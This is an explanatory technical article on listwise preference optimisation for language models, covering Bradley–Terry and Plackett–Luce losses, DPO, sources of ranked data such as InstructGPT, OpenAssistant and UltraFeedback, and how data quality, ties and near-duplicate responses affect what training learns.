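# Listwise preference optimisation from ranked model outputs, and why its gains depend on data quality

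## Preference training and where ranked lists come from

Listwise preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on ranked lists. Each list contains several responses to one prompt, ordered from best to worst by people, an AI judge or a reward model (a model that predicts preference as a numerical score). The methods are part of preference training, in which developers adjust a model that already produces fluent text towards the kind of response people favour. Most preference training compares two responses at a time. Listwise methods use the whole ranking, which gives the model more to learn from but also creates more places where a wrong order can harm training.

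Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains, correctly and briefly, that air scatters blue light more than red. Response B gives the same explanation but adds three paragraphs of padding. Response C claims the sky reflects the sea. A labeller (a person who judges responses for a training set) ranks them A, B, C.

### Comparisons, scores and reward models

The usual unit of preference data is a prompt with two responses and a note of which one won. "A over B" is such a record. It carries no information about how much better A is, so researchers need some way to get from wins to scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response y a score r(y) and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

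P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then A beats B with probability 0.73 and beats C with probability 0.88. Under this model, about one labeller in four would put B, the padded answer, above A, the brief one. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

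A reward model is a neural network that outputs a score r(y) for any prompt and response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made one for its InstructGPT models by replacing the last layer of a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. If A is the winner and scores 2 while B scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score relative to B's.

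The reward model is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first stage, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. In the last, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one called PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model in training is the policy, written π, and the fixed starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. Training maximises

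average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how heavily departures from the reference policy count. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that drifts far away can collect high scores for responses nobody would like. The recipe worked well for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

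### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is also laborious because it involves training several models and generating new text throughout the last stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and most listwise losses build on it.

Fix a prompt and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to it. Maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's responses, of

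log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β

Now define a new probability distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response, which makes the probabilities sum to one. After substitution, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and a small β allows large changes.

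This does not yet help anyone train a model, because computing Z would mean summing over all possible texts. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second is the same for A, B and C, since they answer the same prompt, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B). And the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing except such differences. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π_opt gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

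−log σ( β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) )

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, their implicit rewards become about +0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls to 0.63. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a larger step when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

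The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy. If B is a thousand times likelier than A under the reference policy, then doubling A's probability and halving B's still leaves B 250 times likelier, even though A has the higher implicit reward. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) show in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that, for their own listwise loss, the correct order of implicit rewards carries over to the policy's actual probabilities when β is small enough to overcome the reference policy's bias.

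Rafailov and colleagues note in an appendix that Z also cancels for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response.

### Where the rankings come from

Researchers collect ranked lists partly to save labellers' effort. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that ranking several responses spreads the work of reading the prompt across them. InstructGPT's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses for each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. They first rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked the whole set. The instructions encouraged ties between responses that seemed about equally good. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such an open-ended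 task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which used comparisons among four responses, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

OpenAssistant did the same kind of work with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public corpus of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, to which more than 13,500 people contributed. Volunteers ranked replies by dragging two or more responses to the same message into order, and the project was set to collect three rankings of each reply. Volunteers also wrote the prompts and most of the assistant's replies, so the rankings mainly order human writing.

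Three people will not always agree, so the project merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule counts how many volunteers preferred each response in every pair. It then accepts these results from the strongest majority to the weakest, skipping any that would create a cycle with those already accepted. Suppose two volunteers rank the sky responses A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. Everyone puts A and B above C, and A beats B by two votes to one, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. That ranking alone doesn't show that the volunteers were split on A over B but unanimous on B over C.

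A second source of ranked lists replaces expensive human labour with an AI judge. The main example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the dataset behind much of the research on listwise losses. It uses 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, following a written grading standard and giving a reason for each score. Sorting the responses by their average score gives a ranking. An average of four whole numbers between 1 and 5 can take only 17 values, so exact ties are bound to occur.

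GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt together when it gave these scores, which Cui and colleagues intended to keep its standards from shifting. They found some evidence that this helped when they trained another reward model on overall grades that GPT-4 had given to one response at a time. That model predicted human choices less well than the one trained on the side-by-side scores on one of four test sets (62.0% against 65.2%), and about equally well on the others. But the side-by-side scores were also averages over four qualities rather than single overall grades, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of seeing the responses together.

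The third source, which is cheaper still, is a reward model's ranking of several sampled responses. Liu and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt from their fine-tuned model and compared every pair using a larger model they had trained on human comparisons. They labelled each response with its average probability of winning, so the data kept a score for each response as well as its rank. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train, and ranked them with a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Haldar and colleagues used the same reward model and prompts from the same dataset, but took the five responses from five models of varying ability. No person reads the responses in this method, and the ranking can be no better than the model that scores them.

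### From lists back to pairs

For most of this history, researchers collected ranked lists and then split them into pairs. InstructGPT's reward model learned from every pair that a ranking implies. The ranking A, B, C implies three pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

These pairs are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, memorising its training data at the expense of new cases. Each response in a list of nine appears in eight different pairs, so one pass over the data trains the model on that response eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step and dividing the loss by the number of pairs. The reward model then had to process each response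 only once, and it predicted preferences on new data much better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without the division, prompts with more responses would dominate training because they generate more pairs. OpenAssistant's reward model used the same loss.

At the other extreme, according to Tang and Feng, many academic studies of DPO and its relatives score several responses with a reward model and keep only the highest and the lowest. In the sky example, this keeps A over C and drops B. The remaining pair has the widest gap in score, so under the Bradley–Terry model its order is the least likely to be wrong. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) includes among its baselines one compromise between the two extremes, a scheme from recommender systems that pairs the best response with each of the others. In the sky example,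 this would keep A over B and A over C.

### Measuring the result

Some measures test whether a trained model puts given responses in the right order. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If the target is A, B, C and the policy's implicit rewards give B, A, C, then two pairs agree and one does not, so τ is 1/3. The order A, C, B also scores 1/3, although it puts the best response first. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model gives its highest score to the target ranking's top response, so it separates the two cases. Haldar and colleagues report it together with Spearman's correlation, which is similar to τ but uses the distance between a response's positions in the two rankings.

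A policy could order A, B and C perfectly and still write poor answers itself, so most studies rely on win rate. The policy answers a set of test prompts, a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the policy wins. InstructGPT used human judges, and Rafailov and colleagues mostly used GPT-4. When summarising forum posts, their DPO model won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO.

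Such figures depend on the judge and on the wording of its instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether DPO's or PPO's summaries were better, DPO won 47% of the time. When they also asked it to consider concision, DPO won 54% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. With the simpler instructions, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

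Researchers often evaluate listwise training on two public tests. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the baseline, while Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate.

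## What a ranked list says that separate comparisons do not

Papers on listwise training usually start from the idea that a ranking is more informative than a comparison. This idea combines three claims: a list contains more comparisons than a single pair, collecting those comparisons together takes less work because the labeller reads the prompt only once, and a model learns more from the same comparisons with a loss on the whole ranking than with a loss on each pair. Only the third claim is a reason to train listwise, since anyone who has ranked lists can split them into pairs and use DPO.

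Haldar and colleagues make two of these claims together. They say that ranked feedback provides more information "within a single annotation", and that pairwise methods are inherently less efficient because they ignore the structure of the ranking. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, call the Plackett–Luce loss strictly more informative than any single pair from the same list. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the loss is better than training on all the pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

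### Counting the information

A comparison of two responses has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. Three responses have 6 possible orders (at most 2.6 bits), four have 24 (4.6 bits) and nine have 362,880 (18.5 bits). A ranking carries the maximum only if every order is equally likely beforehand. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Plackett–Luce model gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.49, and a ranking of the three carries about 2 bits on average rather than 2.6.

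Four responses form six pairs, and judging each pair separately allows 2⁶ = 64 patterns of answers. Only 24 of these correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking of four therefore carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, while six separate comparisons can carry up to 6. Some of the extra information is useful, because a cycle is a sign that at least one of the judgements is unreliable. A labeller who must rank the responses cannot record a cycle, so the ranking looks consistent however unsure the labeller was.

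Bits measure how unpredictable a record is, not how useful it is. If a labeller shuffles four responses at random, each list carries the full 4.6 bits, but the model learns nothing from it. How precisely the data determine the scores matters more for training, and statisticians measure this with Fisher information. When there is plenty of data, more Fisher information means a smaller error in the best possible estimate.

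The calculation is short if the responses are equally good. Choosing the best of m such responses provides 2(1 − 1/m) times as much Fisher information about their scores as one comparison does. That is 1 for two responses, 1.33 for three and 1.5 for four, and it never reaches 2. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking is a series of these choices, from K responses down to two, so a whole ranking is worth

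2(K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

independent comparisons. This comes to 3.8 for a list of four, which implies 6 pairs, and to 12.3 for a list of nine, which implies 36.

The ceiling of 2 fits a result in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), which studies a learner that repeatedly picks k options from a larger set to find one close to the best. If the learner sees only the winner each time, the number of rounds it needs grows at the same rate for any k, including two. A larger k helps when the learner sees a ranking of the top few. Most of the value of a long list therefore comes from the order of the responses below the winner.

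### The cost of collecting a list

To judge four responses as six separate pairs, a labeller reads the prompt six times and each response three times. To rank them, the labeller can read everything once, though in practice people will look back. Ranking also takes fewer comparisons, because earlier judgements settle some later ones. Sorting four responses two at a time takes at most five comparisons instead of six, and sorting nine takes at most 19 instead of 36. The saving is limited because people struggle to keep many items in mind. For this reason, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) restrict their analysis in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* to short lists, and cite advice to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

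An AI judge can rank a whole list in a single call. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm, trained with a reward model that learned from GPT-5.6 Luna's judgements of which images showed the most progress on a task. In one test, the judge ranked a single list of three images at each training step, which took 182 calls in total, and the resulting robot opened a drawer in 49% of attempts. Judging four separate pairs per step took 728 calls, and the resulting robot succeeded in 89% of attempts. The difference was not statistically significant, with only five training runs per method, but it gives little reason to think that the single lists were as good as the four pairs.

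The loss did not cause the saving in calls. Katkuri and colleagues also split lists of three into pairs and trained on the pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. This took the same 182 calls, and the robot succeeded in 55% of attempts.

### Joint and pairwise likelihoods

Pairs from one ranked list are not independent observations. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the chance that A ranks above C is 0.88 before any of the ranking is known. It rises to 0.91 once we know that A is above B. If we also know that B is above C, then A must be above C, and the last pair adds no information. Three labellers who each judged one pair would instead give three separate pieces of evidence.

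This affects the loss, because most preference losses are the negative logarithm of a likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the recorded data. For a ranking, the joint likelihood is the probability of the whole order. In the example, the Plackett–Luce model gives A a 0.67 probability of winning among the three and B a 0.73 probability of then beating C, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.49. Splitting the list into pairs means multiplying three Bradley–Terry probabilities instead, which gives 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.47. This is close to 0.49, but it is not the probability of a ranking, because the pairwise products for all six orders add up to only 0.87. The remaining 0.13 is the probability of the two cycles, which no ranking can contain.

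Statisticians call such a product a pairwise likelihood. It is a kind of composite likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of parts of the data as if they were independent. According to the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), maximising it still leads to the correct values under the usual conditions, but the standard errors must be calculated with a different formula. The ordinary formula for independent comparisons overstates the precision. With K equally good responses, the true variance of the estimated scores is (K + 1)/3 times what that formula gives. This is 1.7 times for lists of four and 3.3 times for lists of nine, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry much less information than 36 independent comparisons.

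Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, explain why the pairwise likelihood still finds the right scores. Maximising it amounts to choosing scores so that each item's average rank under the model matches its average rank in the data. The true scores satisfy this condition on average, whether or not the pairs are independent.

Their result also shows that the pairwise loss depends only on each response's average rank, whereas the joint likelihood depends on the individual positions. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every response has an average rank of 2, so the pairwise loss gives all three the same score. The joint likelihood puts B's score 0.35 above the other two, because under the Plackett–Luce model a response that finishes last has lost every successive choice, which happens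 once to A and once to C but never to B.

### How much the joint likelihood gains

Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches for learning a reward model. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and response, and that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. One approach estimates the weights from the joint likelihood of the rankings. The other splits each ranking into all its pairs, as OpenAI did. Zhu and colleagues proved that both estimates converge to the true weights as the number of lists grows, and that the joint estimate is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough lists its errors have a smaller variance. This is because the full likelihood makes the best use of a large dataset if the model is correct, and a product of pairs is not the full likelihood.

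They also simulated lists of four and nine items, using between 10 and 500 lists. The joint estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items.

In simulations, Han and Xu estimated scores for 200 items from 5,800 rankings of three to six items each. The typical error (standard deviation) was 0.124 with the joint likelihood, 0.131 with all the pairs, and 0.220 with only the top choice from each ranking. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of rankings, so the pairwise method would need about 12% more rankings to match the joint likelihood, and the top-choice method would need more than three times as many as the joint likelihood.

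We can calculate the gain exactly when the responses are equally good. The table shows how many independent comparisons one ranked list is worth.

| List size | Pairs implied | Value with a pairwise loss on all pairs | Value with the joint likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Moving from one pair to a list of four raises the value from 1 to 3.6 with the same loss, and then changing the loss adds 0.23. If the model is right, most of the benefit of short lists comes from the additional data.

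### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns very large datasets. For a limited number of lists, Zhu and colleagues could only prove upper bounds on the error, and there the joint estimate looks worse because its bound grows with list size, while the pairwise estimate's bound does not. They attribute this to a loose analysis, and their simulations support that explanation, but they have not proved that the joint estimate is better at a given dataset size. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network.

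A more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average, however many comparisons it learns from. A more efficient loss would not solve this problem. They fix it by lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly.

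The most important assumption is that the ranking model is correct. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the preference between two responses does not depend on what else is in the list, which can go wrong when the list contains near-copies. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, B beats A with probability 0.27. If a near-copy of A with the same score is added, the model lowers B's chance of coming first to 0.16, because B must now beat two responses. But someone who prefers B to A will almost certainly prefer B to the copy as well, so the real chance is still about 0.27. Several samples from one language model can easily be this similar.

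In that example, every pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the pairwise loss would still converge to the correct scores, but the joint likelihood generally would not. The same happens if labellers rank from the bottom up, by repeatedly discarding the worst response. In the earlier example with two labellers, a joint likelihood built for that process would place B 0.35 *below* A and C from the same data. The joint likelihood is more precise because it assumes a particular process by which people produce rankings, while the pairwise loss needs only the weaker assumption that each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model.

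Tang and Feng also derive losses from Mallows-type models, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from a central ranking. These models depend on the positions of the responses, not on the size of the differences between their scores. If labellers behave according to a different ranking model from the one assumed, the joint likelihood is not guaranteed to be efficient.

The theorem's guarantee applies only to the full likelihood of a correct model, so it doesn't cover every loss that uses a whole list. Haldar and colleagues propose an objective that estimates a divergence between preferred and less preferred responses. Because this isn't the likelihood of a ranking, their statistical argument against pairwise methods doesn't show that their own loss is more efficient. *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood* (2016) gives a counterexample to the general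 intuition that composite likelihoods built from larger parts of the data are more efficient. In it, multiplying the probabilities of single observations sometimes gives a more precise estimate than multiplying those of pairs.

### Do all the pairs contain everything in the ranking?

The ranking A, B, C contains the same information about order as its three pairwise comparisons, so training on every pair discards none of it. This is one reason to doubt that listwise training adds anything.

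I think this objection is right about the data. Tang and Feng warn that reducing rankings to pairs risks "discarding potentially valuable information", but how much is lost depends on which pairs are kept. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs. Keeping only the best and worst responses discards five of them, while keeping all six pairs discards nothing, so any remaining advantage of a listwise method has to come from how its loss uses them. An experiment that compares a listwise loss on full lists with DPO on one pair from each list changes both the data and the loss, so we can't tell from its result which change helped.

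In their main experiment, Katkuri and colleagues changed only the loss, keeping the list sizes, the image sampling method and the number of calls to the judge the same. They trained reward models on lists of three, four or five images, using either the Plackett–Luce loss or a Bradley–Terry loss on all the implied pairs. Testing each list size on three robot tasks gave nine comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss had the higher average success rate in six of them and the Plackett–Luce loss in three. The largest difference was in pressing a button with lists of five, where the Plackett–Luce loss averaged 26% and the Bradley–Terry loss 7%. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

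Each average came from only five training runs, and success rates varied widely between runs, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage as small as the one in the table above. It is still evidence against the idea that splitting a list into pairs is a serious handicap. Katkuri and colleagues also describe work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings make learning under the Plackett–Luce model more efficient in theory, but a Bradley–Terry loss on the split rankings took less computation and performed better in practice.

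### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking does not show how far apart the responses are, so neither loss can recover the gaps from one list. In the sky example, most people would consider the padded answer B much closer in quality to A than to the false answer C. If B were instead another false answer, slightly better than C, the ranking would still be A, B, C. With many rankings of the same responses, researchers could estimate the gaps from how often labellers disagree, but a typical dataset has one ranking per prompt.

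This can direct training effort to the wrong pairs. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. In one, the better solution has a reward 10 points higher, and the model gives the correct order a probability of about 50%. In the other, the rewards are almost equal, and the model gives the correct order a probability of only 8%. The size of a pairwise update depends on the probability of the wrong order, so the nearly equal pair gets an update almost twice as large (0.92 against 0.50). The Plackett–Luce loss also uses only the order, so it treats large and trivial gaps the same way. Some listwise losses therefore use score values as well as ranks. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead ranks the comparisons by how strong the preference is, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger differences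 in score.

A strict ranking also hides ties. Four responses have 75 possible orders if ties are allowed, but only 24 if not. A labeller who finds A and B equally good has to order them arbitrarily, and the result looks the same as a firm judgement.

Finally, a ranking gives no information about absolute quality. Plackett–Luce probabilities, like Bradley–Terry ones, depend only on differences between scores, so Han and Xu have to fix the sum of the scores at zero to estimate them. Unlike a ranking, separate ratings such as those from InstructGPT's labellers can show that a whole set is poor. If all three answers about the sky were false, a loss trained on their order would still raise the probability of the best one relative to the other two.

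## Losses built on a probability model of rankings

Any probability model of rankings can provide a training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded order. DPO does this for pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model. For longer lists, most researchers use the Plackett–Luce model, while a newer family of losses uses Mallows-type models.

### The Plackett–Luce loss

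The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which each remaining response's chance of being next is proportional to exp(r(y)). For the three sky responses, this gives

P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

C has no factor of its own because the last pick has only one option. A list of K responses therefore has K − 1 factors.

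To get a loss for the policy, Rafailov and colleagues substitute the expression for the reward that they derived for DPO. Write s(y) for the implicit reward, so that r(y) = s(y) + β log Z. Every exponential then becomes Z^β · exp(s(y)). The factor Z^β appears in the numerator and in each term of the denominator, so it cancels at every stage. For responses y₁ to y_K, ranked from best to worst, the loss is

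−Σ log( exp(s(yᵢ)) / [exp(s(yᵢ)) + … + exp(s(y_K))] ), summed over i from 1 to K − 1

With two responses, only one factor remains. Dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(s(y₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y₁) − s(y₂)))), which is σ(s(y₁) − s(y₂)), so the loss is the DPO loss.

If A, B and C have implicit rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two stages have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.73, as before. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.49, and the listwise loss is 0.41 + 0.31 = 0.72. The pairwise losses for A over B, A over C and B over C are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.31, which sum to 0.75. The totals are close, but the two losses change the scores differently.

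### The gradient at each stage

At each stage, let p be the probability that the model gives to the labeller's pick. A training step raises the score of that response in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers the score of each other remaining response in proportion to that response's own probability. The table shows these changes for scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking A from all three | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
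| Picking B over C | 0 | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| Plackett–Luce total | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Total for the three pairwise losses | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |

The first stage pushes B down more than C because B is the stronger rival to A. The second stage then pushes B back up. Tang and Feng point out that this scaling by relative reward distinguishes the loss from DPO, which compares the preferred response with only one rival.

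The pushes in each row sum to zero because the loss depends only on differences between scores. The loss can therefore fall even while A becomes less probable, as long as B and C lose more. DPO has the same property.

The Plackett–Luce loss is less symmetric for long lists, where it initially pushes hardest on the worst response. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so all the responses still in the list are equally likely to be picked. In a list of K responses, the best one gets a single upward push of 1 − 1/K. The worst is never picked, so it gets a downward push at every stage. In a list of five, the total push is +0.80 for the best response and −1.28 for the worst. In a list of nine, the totals are +0.89 and −1.83.

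### Preference Ranking Optimization

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) derived the same product from InfoNCE, a loss that trains a network to identify one correct item among several. Applied to a ranking, InfoNCE separates the best response from the others but ignores the order of the others. They therefore applied it repeatedly, dropping the top response each time, and noted that the result resembled the Plackett–Luce model.

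The PRO method differs from the loss above in its score, which is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under the policy. Averaging stops long responses from scoring lower simply because they contain more tokens. PRO uses no reference policy, so the score measures how likely a response is rather than how much its probability has changed.

PRO also adds a supervised loss that trains the model to reproduce the top response. Song and colleagues included this loss to keep the text fluent. It also makes up for the weakness described above, since it rewards a higher probability for the best response regardless of the other responses' probabilities. The loss has a weight of 0.05 × (K − 1)², which is 0.05 for pairs and 0.8 for lists of five. PRO received higher reward-model scores than DPO even when both were trained on pairs, so at least that gain did not come from longer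 rankings.

Song and colleagues also worried that the loss treats every lower response as equally wrong, even one nearly as good as the winner. Their second version aims to penalise responses more heavily the further they fall below the stage's winner. It multiplies each lower response's score by the gap between its reward-model score and the winner's, and multiplies the winner's own score by the largest gap.

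The formula doesn't always achieve this. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a larger gap also shrinks that response's term in the denominator. Suppose the gaps are 1 for B and 2 for C, and the policy gives all three responses the same average log-probability. The loss pushes C down more than B only if that average is above −0.69, which corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. Below that, it pushes B down more, even though B is the better response.

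### Single-best and top-k feedback

Sometimes labellers record only their favourite, or rank only the best few. Tang and Feng's framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), covers these cases by fitting a probability model to whatever part of the ranking is available.

If the data contain only the winner w, the loss is the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss:

−log( exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(y)) ), with the sum over the whole list

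Economists call the underlying model the multinomial logit. Tang and Feng rewrite the loss as −log σ(s(w) − log Σ exp(s(y))), where the sum now leaves out the winner. This is the DPO loss with all the losing responses combined into one. In the sky example, B and C together are equivalent to a single losing response with a score of log(e + 1) = 1.31, and the loss is 0.41. *STAIF* (2026) uses this version to train models to follow complex instructions.

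The top-k loss keeps the first k stages. Its derivation adds up the probabilities of all full rankings that begin with the recorded k responses. These rankings share the first k factors, and the products of their remaining factors sum to one because they cover every possible order of the other responses. The unranked responses stay in the denominators because the labeller placed them below the top k.

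For example, five responses have 120 possible full rankings but only 20 possible ordered top-two lists. The next table compares the pushes on five responses with equal scores.

| True position | Single best | Top 2 | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.80 | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| 2 | −0.20 | +0.55 | +0.55 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.45 | +0.22 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.45 | −1.28 |

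Top-two feedback gives the best two responses the same pushes as a full ranking, and spreads the downward push evenly over the rest. Discarding the order of the rest is practical because responses that nobody would choose are often hard to rank. Tang and Feng suggest that a larger k makes training depend more on high-quality data.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds of picking A rather than B are exp(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is in the list. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), lets rankings of different sets of responses all contribute to one set of scores. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) explicitly assumes IIA so that rankings of small batches of an agent's attempts fit a single overall order.

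One derivation of the Plackett–Luce model shows where the assumption comes from. In this derivation, a labeller's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, and the labeller sorts the responses by impression. If the noise is independent for each response and follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail), the rankings follow the model exactly. But the noise is not independent for similar responses, since someone who dislikes one brief answer will probably dislike another.

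In the earlier example, a near-copy of A made the model underestimate B's chance of winning. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that near-copies can even reverse the learned order. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer brief answers and 40% prefer long ones, and the list contains a brief answer A, a near-copy of A, and a long answer B. Labellers who prefer brief answers split evenly between the first two, so the shares of first places are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A single-best loss matches these shares by scoring B above A by log(0.4 / 0.3) = 0.29. If the list had contained only A and B, A would have scored higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

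The reversal happens because the data record only the favourite. If the same labellers rank all three responses, with the two brief answers in random order, the full Plackett–Luce loss puts A ahead of B by 0.69. The order is right, but the gap should be 0.41, so the bias now favours the response with a copy. A would come out slightly ahead even if only 45% of labellers preferred brief answers. A pairwise loss on all three pairs gives the correct gap.

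Xu and colleagues also worked out when single-best feedback fails in a simple model with two kinds of response and plenty of data. Suppose 80% of the sampled responses are of the kind that most labellers prefer. In lists of two, any majority is enough for this kind to get the higher score, but their formula implies that it needs 66% of labellers in lists of four and 77% in lists of nine. A policy that already writes mostly popular responses makes the problem worse, because those responses compete with one another to be picked as best.

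They tested this with a reward model and one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Each training list contained one short answer from GPT-3.5 and either one or three more informative answers from GPT-4. A simulated labeller chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both cases. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted the choice correctly in around 70% of test comparisons. After training on lists of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it gave the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores. In those lists, the labeller's GPT-4 choices were split among three similar answers, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The researchers built the lists to expose this flaw, so the result shows that it can affect a real network but doesn't measure how often it does.

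Splitting rankings into pairs isn't a complete solution. It works in the 60/40 example because those pairs happen to fit the Bradley–Terry model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues for the strict requirement that adding copies of existing responses should leave the learned reward function unchanged, not just the winner. According to the review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), standard Bradley–Terry reward learning fails a version of this requirement that uses near-copies. A reweighted loss meets it if similar responses have similar chances of winning.

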